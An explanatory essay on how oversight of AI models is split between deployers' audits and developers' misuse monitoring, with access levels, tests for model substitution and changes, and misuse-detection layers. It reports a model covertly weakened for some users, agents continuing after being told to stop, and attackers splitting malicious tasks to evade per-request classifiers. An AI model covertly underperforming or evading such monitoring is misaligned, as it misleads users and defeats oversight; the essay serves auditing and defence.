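# Dividing oversight of AI models between deployers' audits and developers' misuse monitoring

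## What deployers and developers each want to see

Many organisations now do part of their work with an AI model that another company built. The developer is the company that trained the model and controls its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or products. They have reasons to monitor different things, and each needs some access to what the other holds.

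For example, a bank might use a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, to review client files. A loan officer opens an application and asks for a summary and whether the stated income matches the account statements. The bank's software sends the model these questions along with the client's file, which includes the client's salary and debts. The loan officer is the end user. The client isn't a user but has a lot to lose if the file leaks.

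The bank may buy the model directly from the developer or through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which hosts the model. Sometimes there is also an independent auditor, a third party given access to check claims about the model or its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not count a developer's internal audit department as independent, even if it works separately from the product teams.

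The example is close to real cases. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, one customer describes logs that "stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

### Two kinds of checking

The bank checks both the model and the company behind it. It wants to know whether the summary leaves out a second mortgage, whether two applicants with the same finances get the same answer, whether last week's update changed anything, and whether the developer treats the client files as it promised. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, describes what American bank supervisors regard as sound practice with bought-in models. The supervisors accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still want the bank to understand the model's design, development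 data and performance, and to keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance is unenforceable and a footnote excludes generative AI, but it fairly reflects what a bank's model-risk staff are used to asking a vendor for.

The developer, by contrast, wants to see how people use the model. Anthropic reports attempted misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through business customers' stolen logins. Misuse can therefore come from an honest bank's account, and the bank would presumably want to know. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a risk that comes from the model itself. An agent, which is a model working through a long task on its own, may continue after the user has told it to stop. The developer and the bank have much the same interest in watching for this.

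### What there is to look at

Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run, study and alter the model. The training data are separate, and a party can have one without the other. A content log is a stored record of prompts and responses, which for the bank amounts to a second copy of its client files in somebody's storage. Metadata are details of a request other than its content, such as its time, the account it came from and the volume of use.

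Metadata can reveal something about a client's content without reproducing it. For example, OpenAI classes the outputs of its classifiers (small automated systems that label a request as, say, possible fraud) as metadata derived from customer content. Metadata can also be shared more widely than content. For one class of hosted models, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* rules out sharing prompts and outputs with the model's provider but allows Microsoft to pass on customer contact details and usage volume.

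The last object is the safeguard settings: which filters run on the traffic, what they block, and who can switch them off.

How deep a party can look is a further matter. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

- Black-box access: the tester sends inputs and analyses the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the tester also gets some internal information, for example the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.
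- White-box access: the tester has the whole system, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), and can fine-tune it, that is, train it further.
- Outside-the-box access: the tester gets information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

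A tester with black-box access can run test sets and try out attacks by hand, but needs more access to fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities or to trace the internal mechanism behind an answer. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, this allows every test that full white-box access allows, which matters a good deal for the argument over weights.

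Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish depth of access to a model from information about it and time to test it. They point out that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bank, by contrast, has black-box access and not much information, but it can test the model on its own files for as long as it uses it. For audits, Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with the developer's staff, which an ordinary customer is unlikely to get.

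### What each side sees in four forms of deployment

What each party can see depends mostly on whose machines run the model. For the developer's own API (application programming interface, through which the bank's software calls the model), the table draws on OpenAI's documentation. For Amazon's cloud service Bedrock it uses AWS's *Data retention*, and for a sealed installation on the customer's premises it uses information from Google Cloud. For open weights, which anyone can download, it follows *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

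| Form of deployment | What the deployer sees | What the developer sees | What a separate cloud provider sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's API (OpenAI, default terms) | Its own prompts and the responses; no weights | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days, plus account and usage data | There is none |
| Cloud provider's service (Anthropic's Claude Fable models on Bedrock) | Its own prompts and the responses; no weights | No prompts or responses | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them |
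| Sealed installation (Google's Gemini, connected version) | Its own prompts and the responses; the weights stay in protected memory | A continuous signal that the installation is intact | There is none |
| Open weights on the deployer's machines | The weights and everything the model computes; often no training data | Nothing | Nothing |

These are the default terms. Some customers get different ones, such as zero data retention, in which the provider promises not to store prompts or responses after processing a request.

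In the cloud row, the developer has in effect handed part of its monitoring to the cloud provider. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its Fable models, but according to AWS, Amazon stores and reviews the traffic, and Anthropic never receives it. A bank that sets its Bedrock account to retain no data gets an error message when it calls these models, unless it has an approved exemption.

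Who runs the models and processes the prompts can vary by cloud. A Microsoft Learn forum reply from May 2026 described the Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry service as running on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, with Anthropic processing the prompts. A forum reply is weak evidence, and the arrangement may have changed since. Still, the bank has to find out who runs the machines, because it may not be the company that sends the invoice.

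In the sealed installation, the model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which use hardware protection to keep the machine's owner from reading their contents. Remote attestation lets Google check which software is running. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents this as protection for both the weights and the customer's prompts. Google also sells the underlying platform in an air-gapped form, which has no outside connection and so cuts off the live signal to the developer. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, described this form as authorised for US government work at Secret and Top Secret level.

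### The argument for structured access

The first two rows of the table are examples of structured access, which means letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the means to rebuild it. Shevlane (2022) named and defended this approach in *Structured Access*. He argues that a model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can copy and share. Publishing the file gives away both, while an interface lets people use the tool within limits without getting the file.

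Shevlane thinks a developer can't publish just some of the information and hold back the dangerous part. When the information is knowledge of how to do something, he sees no point at which a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers therefore released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People couldn't use the chatbot at all without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it. A developer also can't take back information it has published or stop recipients from passing it on.

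Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, called use controls, governs who may use the model and for what. The developer can build these into the software or the access procedure, for instance by vetting customers and turning away anyone who wants the model for medical diagnosis. The second set, called modification and reproduction controls, stops users from removing the use controls. Without it, a customer who dislikes a restriction can retrain the model to remove it.

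Shevlane favours cloud services because both sets are easier to enforce there. The developer can watch the traffic, cap the number of queries, block customers who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. His example is a company that builds a chatbot for mathematics questions on OpenAI's GPT-3. Because OpenAI can see the prompts, it could notice if the company quietly turned the product into something more general. It could also notice if a bank's loan assistant began answering questions about malware. For models that run on the user's own hardware, Shevlane lists several protections, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone changes them, but he calls the effort "an uphill struggle". He also says that a developer could not directly monitor how these models are used.

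The sealed installation has since weakened one part of Shevlane's 2022 case for cloud access. Google Cloud states that if the signal from the customer's machine to Google stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This gives the developer a form of control that Shevlane thought much harder to get with local software. But the signal does not show what the customer asks the model, so the cloud still has an advantage in monitoring.

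Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved partners only and Claude Fable 5.2 for general use. Anthropic runs real-time safety classifiers on all traffic, even for customers temporarily exempt from storage.

This leaves the bank without a copy of the model, so it can neither inspect its internals nor freeze a version it has already tested. The developer can change the rules or withdraw access, and someone outside the bank may be watching its traffic. Shevlane believed that monitoring could respect privacy, but he listed how to do it among the questions still to answer. To restore some of what users lose, he proposed that outsiders could submit analysis code for the developer to run on the model, with the results sent back to them, and that trusted people could have special logins. But he had researchers in mind. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests logins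 that give researchers "deeper model access than commercial users" such as the bank.

He responds to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands. He argues that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that open release spreads less power than people suppose, because those who download a model are free to use it but gain no say in how others use it. This is a good answer for someone who wants AI under democratic control, but a poor one for the bank, which wants to inspect a supplier's product and has no wish to govern other users. The freedom to take the model apart is useful for that inspection.

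### Where the two aims collide

Tetali of OpenAI complains in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that people often frame misuse prevention and customer privacy as a trade-off because they assume safety requires broad access to user data. That assumption is wrong much of the time, for the bank's checks as well as the developer's.

The bank can check a lot without access to the model's weights. It can run old loan files with known outcomes through the model and count the errors, or alter an applicant's age or surname to see whether the answer changes. It can then repeat these tests after every update. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system in use. It also notes that a tester can put the same question to a model again and again, which is hard to do with a human hiring manager.

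Casper and colleagues are right that such testing has limits. Nobody can try every input, so testers miss rare failures and hidden triggers. A model may pass a simple discrimination test while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer that knows the test can patch the answers. The bank also tests the model and its filters together, so it can't tell which of them produced a refusal. Hidden triggers are a problem for both the bank and an auditor who has to establish that the model will never help anyone build a weapon, but the number of possible inputs is less of a problem for the bank because it has one narrow task.

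The developer can catch some misuse without any employee reading a client's file. A classifier can score each request, and Anthropic keeps the results even for customers whose prompts and responses it does not store. Metadata can also help. For example, a burst of requests from a loan officer's account in the middle of the night could point to a stolen password. But software still has to process the file, and a strict bank may object to that too.

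Deployers' and developers' needs conflict over misuse that is spread across many requests. Someone preparing a cyberattack can split the work into harmless-looking pieces across sessions and accounts, and a system that scores each piece and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic concluded that somebody must store the content for a meaningful period, and settled on 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the rule to "be unpopular with customers". OpenAI agrees that some harmful intentions show only across interactions, but disputes that its staff need access to the content. It proposes that automated systems examine the stored material and send OpenAI a signal with the category and severity of the problem. Both developers therefore think that detecting this kind of misuse requires storing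 prompts and responses. Who holds the store and who can read it are still unsettled, and the bank cares about these questions as much as the developer does because the store contains client files.

The conflict over the weights is narrower than it first appears. The bank, or an auditor on its behalf, may have good reason to run white-box tests, but those tests do not require taking away a copy of the model. The developer has most reason to refuse a copy, because it cannot see what happens to a model that runs elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source, and that a fix reaches only users who choose to install it. A bank that downloads such a model can inspect the weights as closely as it likes, but has to monitor its own users without the developer's help.

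Safeguard settings are harder to share. Suppose the bank's fraud team pastes a scam email into the model to ask how it works, and a filter blocks the request. To do its job, the team would like to know what the filter blocks. But Charnock and colleagues warn that access to the safety classifiers reveals their weak spots and the ways around them, information that would help an attacker if it leaked. A sealed machine can stop people from copying the weights, but it can do little to contain what the fraud team has learned about the filter.

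## Deciding what the deployer needs to verify

The bank can list the claims it relies on and work out the least access it needs to settle each one, instead of asking its supplier for the weights or for full transparency. The ordinary API and a good set of test cases are enough for some claims, but API calls can't settle those that depend on what is in the developer's storage systems or training records.

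The table uses the access levels of Casper and colleagues, from black-box to outside-the-box.

| What the bank wants to know | Least access that settles it | What the ordinary API shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this the model the bank tested? | A trusted reference to compare it with, or a signed hardware statement of what is running | Whether the answers have changed since the bank last collected some |
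| Does it perform well on the bank's own cases? | Black-box access and enough cases with known answers | The pass rate, to whatever precision the bank will pay for |
| Is it silently restricted? | The developer's safeguard settings and records of when they act, or the same model without safeguards | Open refusals, and large drops in quality on topics the bank thinks to test |
| Does the supplier handle data as promised? | Outside-the-box access to storage settings, access records and backups | Almost nothing |
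| Was the training data lawful? | Outside-the-box access to records of sources and licences, plus a legal opinion | Now and then, a passage the model reproduces from memory |
| Does it have hidden behaviour? | None settles it; white-box access allows a better search | Only behaviour that the test inputs happen to trigger |

None of these rows requires the bank to have its own copy of a closed model, though there is good evidence that auditors need deeper access than the API gives.

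### Measuring performance on the bank's own cases

Suppose the bank has old loan files with known outcomes, and the version of the model it approved gave a correct summary for 80% of them. The developer then updates the model, and the bank wants to know whether the pass rate has fallen to 75%. With 100 files the difference comes to five files, which could easily be luck. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of files needed for each version:

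n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

That is about 1,100 files per version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which checks for improvement as well as decline. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if there is one.

The size of the drop has the largest effect on the number of files needed, because the formula squares it. Detecting a drop to 70% takes about 290 files per version, a drop to 78% about 6,500, and a drop to 79% more than 25,000.

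The bank needs fewer files if it runs the same ones through both versions and looks at those whose result changed. If 10% of the files went from pass to fail and 5% from fail to pass, about 470 files would be enough. But this comparison requires the old version's answers, which the bank can't collect once the developer has retired that version. The bank should therefore save a full set of answers on the day it approves a model.

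Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A bank that tests weekly at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the model never changes. It can set a stricter threshold, or repeat the test on new files before complaining. The files also need variety, since 1,100 mortgage applications from one branch are a poor guide to how the model handles business loans.

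### Comparing the API with a reference copy

The pass rate is an imprecise way to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. A provider can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights with less precision), and the score may barely change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured Llama 3 70B at 78.17% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and a quantised version at 77.84%. By the formula above, telling the two apart would take about 250,000 questions per version, and MMLU has about 14,000.

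Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. In the same experiments, the models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction often made them claim another identity.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the answers instead. The tester collects one sample from the API and another from a trusted reference, such as the published weights, with the same prompts and settings. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If the API runs the reference model, an API answer should match a reference answer about as often as two reference answers match each other. The test therefore computes a distance:

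distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the two samples

This is a form of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy statistic. To see whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the distance each time. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the original, the two sources differ.

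In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia passages an average of ten times each, with at most 50 tokens per continuation. With these 250 continuations from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker against fp16, a mild reduction in precision. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it). Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than $1.

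The test can detect a difference but can't identify its cause. The provider may have cheated, or it may have quantised the model, added a watermark or got a setting wrong. A bank would want to know about any of these.

A dishonest provider can evade the test. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, the test did no better than chance when the provider sent 20% of requests to a quantised copy of the model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by using unpublished files that look like its ordinary work and spreading them through the day.

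*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to catch such partial swaps. The test has to allow for differences between honest providers, for example in temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A different temperature shifts the whole batch of answers, whereas a swapped model leaves a few that look odd at any temperature. The tester runs a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each API answer is under it. The tester then finds the one temperature that best fits the batch and counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above what is typical for the model. The endpoint fails if there are more of these than honest settings would explain.

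With 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges, API-TAIL caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. On short answers, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a rank-based test never caught the main substitutes at that rate. API-TAIL's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints with no substitution. But it had no power in one set-up, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that set-up was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's own platform, which is presumably the swap customers would find hardest to notice.

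### Checking a closed model

Some tests need a copy of the model. They suit open-weight models, but the bank has no copy of Claude or GPT, so it can't use API-TAIL or the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which nobody had yet tried against a provider who knows how it works. It also can't compare log probabilities (the scores a model assigns to each possible next token) with those of a reference copy, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software check.

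If the bank buys through an intermediary, it can compare the intermediary's answers with those from the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 endpoints, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, with no false alarms in 16 controls. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also covers resellers that mix genuine and substitute answers, and estimates the share of substitutes.

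Such tests are useful for checking unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three of them, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A bank is unlikely to buy from an anonymous reseller, but a contractor that writes software for it might. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an endpoint that passes today may have a different model behind it next week.

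If the bank buys directly from the developer, it has no independent reference, but it can compare today's answers with those it saved earlier. Gao and colleagues also propose this use for their test. The comparison will reveal a change, but it can't establish that the developer was serving the advertised model in the first place.

### Watching for changes

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a cheap way to detect changes to a model served through an API. They send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with its log probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year.

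Researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, and Anthropic's API returned none in Cai and colleagues' March 2025 survey. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the text of the replies. They search for prompts where two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At the lowest temperature, the reply to such a prompt varies between the two tokens, and even a tiny change to the weights can make one of them appear every time.

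Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method needs a low temperature setting and a visible first token, and it failed on two endpoints because the reasoning was hidden.

Either method can raise an alarm because of new hardware, a software bug or a new model, and the alarm doesn't show which one caused it. An alarm is useful for deciding when to spend money on running the 1,100 files again. The bank shouldn't count on the developer to notice a problem first. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the worst point, and went undetected for weeks.

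Customers may also want to check whether the API delivered the reasoning effort they were billed for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) extends outside auditing to this question.

### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Substitution tests are meant to detect changes that affect a large share of requests. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a change that affected very few. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

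Anthropic treated requests about frontier model development differently. These included requests about building pretraining pipelines or designing chips for machine learning. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand over to another model. Instead, Anthropic would limit its effectiveness with methods such as these:

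- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to alter the model's behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected little other effect on behaviour and said that Claude would "still respond helpfully", according to the passage reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

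If each request has a 0.03% chance of triggering the intervention, an outside tester would have needed about 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. The chance of triggering it at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997.

This assumes that the tester draws requests at random from all of Anthropic's traffic. The bank's requests are mostly loan files, which would hardly ever set off a classifier for AI development, so it could send far more than 10,000 without seeing an intervention. A company that trains models would have encountered one quickly. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have triggered the intervention.

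But a tester who encountered the intervention might not recognise it, because the user got an answer with no refusal or notice, and weak training code looks like any other bad answer. To show that a restriction caused the bad answers, a tester would need many affected answers and a comparable set from an unrestricted version. If the restriction lowered the pass rate from 80% to 75%, the tester would need 1,100 affected requests, or about 3.7 million random ones. Even if it lowered the rate to 40%, the tester would need about 23 affected requests, or about 77,000 random ones. The obvious version to compare with was Mythos 5, which ordinary customers could not use. Change detectors would also have missed the restriction, because a prompt consisting of the letter "x" doesn't look like AI research.

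Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting the model and for hiding the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) expresses concern about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contractual ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said that an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

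Critics objected both to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why AI research did not get a visible filter too. The different treatment made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position.

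Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected other complaints. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which in his view both advances the frontier and concentrates power. The research firm SemiAnalysis also complained that the model was degrading the firm's work on running AI models on graphics chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026).

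Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Its apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. On the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason with a category, but customers can opt in to having another model answer instead.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also defended it on national security grounds, saying it didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips. Zvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help its competitors, but that hiding the refusal was a serious mistake. That distinction seems right for deployers. A deployer can plan around a restriction it knows about, for instance by using another model for that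 work, but if the restriction is hidden, it can't tell whether a bad answer in its performance tests reflects what the model can do.

Programming tests in the system card show how much a notice helps. In Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Detecting a gap that small from the scores alone takes about 1,400 independent trials per version, and the Mythos 5 score comes from 445 trials. When fallbacks are visible, a tester can count them instead. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Anthropic's Fable 5 trials. The bank's fraud team could also count its blocked requests by category and take the list to the supplier.

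The deployer would still rely on Anthropic to send the notices. The public learned about the hidden restriction because Anthropic published it in the system card, and outside testers would have struggled to catch a developer that published nothing.

### What outside testing cannot settle

The bank cannot tell from the API's answers whether the supplier deletes its prompts or keeps them. It could put an invented client into its prompts and watch for the name to turn up elsewhere, but the name's absence would prove very little. Somebody has to inspect the storage systems to check a promise of deletion, and the bank needs a legal or contractual right to send them. Secure enclaves, which Cai and colleagues favour, can show a customer which code and weights are running and protect its inputs, but the customer has to trust the maker of the chip.

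Training data is just as hard to check from outside. Anthropic describes the data for Fable 5 as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It adds that its crawler follows website operators' instructions and doesn't enter password-protected pages. A lawyer can't tell from this whether a particular book was in the data, or on what terms Anthropic got it. If the model reproduces a page of the book, that is some evidence that the developer trained on it, but it doesn't show where the copy came from. Access to the weights wouldn't help much, because they don't include a list of sources.

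Even extensive testing can miss hidden behaviour. Suppose someone has tampered with the loan assistant so that it leaves out the debts of any applicant whose file contains a certain phrase. If the bank tests a million varied files and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about three in a million files like those. But whoever tampered with the assistant will put the phrase in a file on purpose, and a single large enough loan would make the attack worthwhile.

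## Deciding what the developer must see to catch misuse

The developer has to find a few harmful users among a very large number of ordinary ones. It does this in layers that need different data. A filter can check a request as it passes through without storing it, but an investigator needs a record of what an account did last week. The bank will object much more to the record than to the filter, so the developer should be able to explain what misuse it would miss without the record.

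### Four layers of detection

Real-time classifiers score requests one at a time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models, each of which looks for one type of violation while the conversation continues. If one detects an attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer. A classifier needs the text of the request only for as long as it takes to respond, so it works under zero data retention.

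Account and payment metadata show who opened an account, how they pay, where they connect from and how much they use the model. Anthropic compares accounts with typical use to find oddities such as sudden spikes. This works well against people who open accounts in bulk. In 2026 the company uncovered a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning and traced it to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which used the answers to help train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Metadata can help Anthropic link such accounts to one organisation and ban them together, but Anthropic can't use metadata to tell a phishing email from a loan summary of the same length.

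Cross-request detection means checking many requests, sessions or accounts together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and the security tools that can spot it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack. To connect them, the developer has to store some information from the first conversation until the second. One of Anthropic's methods is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then checks the summaries for signs that the account as a whole is being used for harm. A summary exposes less than the full text, but whoever designs it has to guess what a later check will need.

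The last layer is human investigation. A person opens the flagged material, works out who is behind it, looks for related accounts and compares the findings with outside information, such as other companies' reports. This takes the most data and time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read retained conversations, and only in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag.

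Investigators also see the secrets of people who did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. While investigating this, Anthropic found that an engineer at a large state-owned company had revealed internal code and live credentials from several major Chinese companies. The engineer thought the requests were going to Moonshot's model and could not have known that Anthropic would receive them. A bank that objects to human review is worried about this kind of exposure.

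### Cases of misuse spread over many requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, which carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

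Some of the evidence was in the metadata. At its peak the operation sent several requests a second, more than any person could. Claude also received far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as confirmation that it was analysing stolen information. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity, then spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims.

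Anthropic does not explain which stored data its investigators used. They could have detected an automated operation from counts of requests and words alone. But a bank that summarises thousands of loan files overnight also sends requests very fast, with long inputs and short outputs. Without reading some of the text, investigators would find it hard to tell the two apart, and harder still to work out which victims to notify.

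The September 2026 threat report describes a larger operation against roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. They took bulk student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions so that each session could continue from the last.

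The report leaves out how Anthropic first noticed this group. A classifier might have caught part of the operation in a single session, since the operators reused their saved target lists each time. Stored content would have mattered more for connecting the separate lines of work. In one, the operators looked for flaws in network and security appliances. In another, they tried to break into the same kind of appliances at government organisations. Honest researchers also look for such flaws, so someone who saw only the first line of work could easily have mistaken it for defensive research.

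Other cases in the report give more direct evidence that splitting the work weakens single-request checks. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free accounts across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks. A group in Yemen wrote rocket guidance software over many sessions, none of which revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In a Russian procurement case, the individual requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which any purchasing department might ask for.

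### Stolen customer credentials

The cases most relevant to the bank are those in which criminals used a genuine customer's API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to the developer. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against 42 organisations, at least 14 of which suffered intrusions. In both cases the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

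The account and payment details in such a case belong to an honest company, so identity checks find nothing wrong. Unusual hours or volumes may reveal the thief, but the activist's software mixed its requests with the owner's. The content is often a better clue, because a bank has little reason to probe a political party's website. Anthropic says this kind of theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

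The bank's application logs wouldn't help much either, because a thief with the key can call the API from another machine, and those requests never pass through the bank's software. The record at the API end may be the only one that contains them. If the bank has zero data retention and nobody keeps that record, the bank can see from its bill that someone used the key but can't find out what they did with it.

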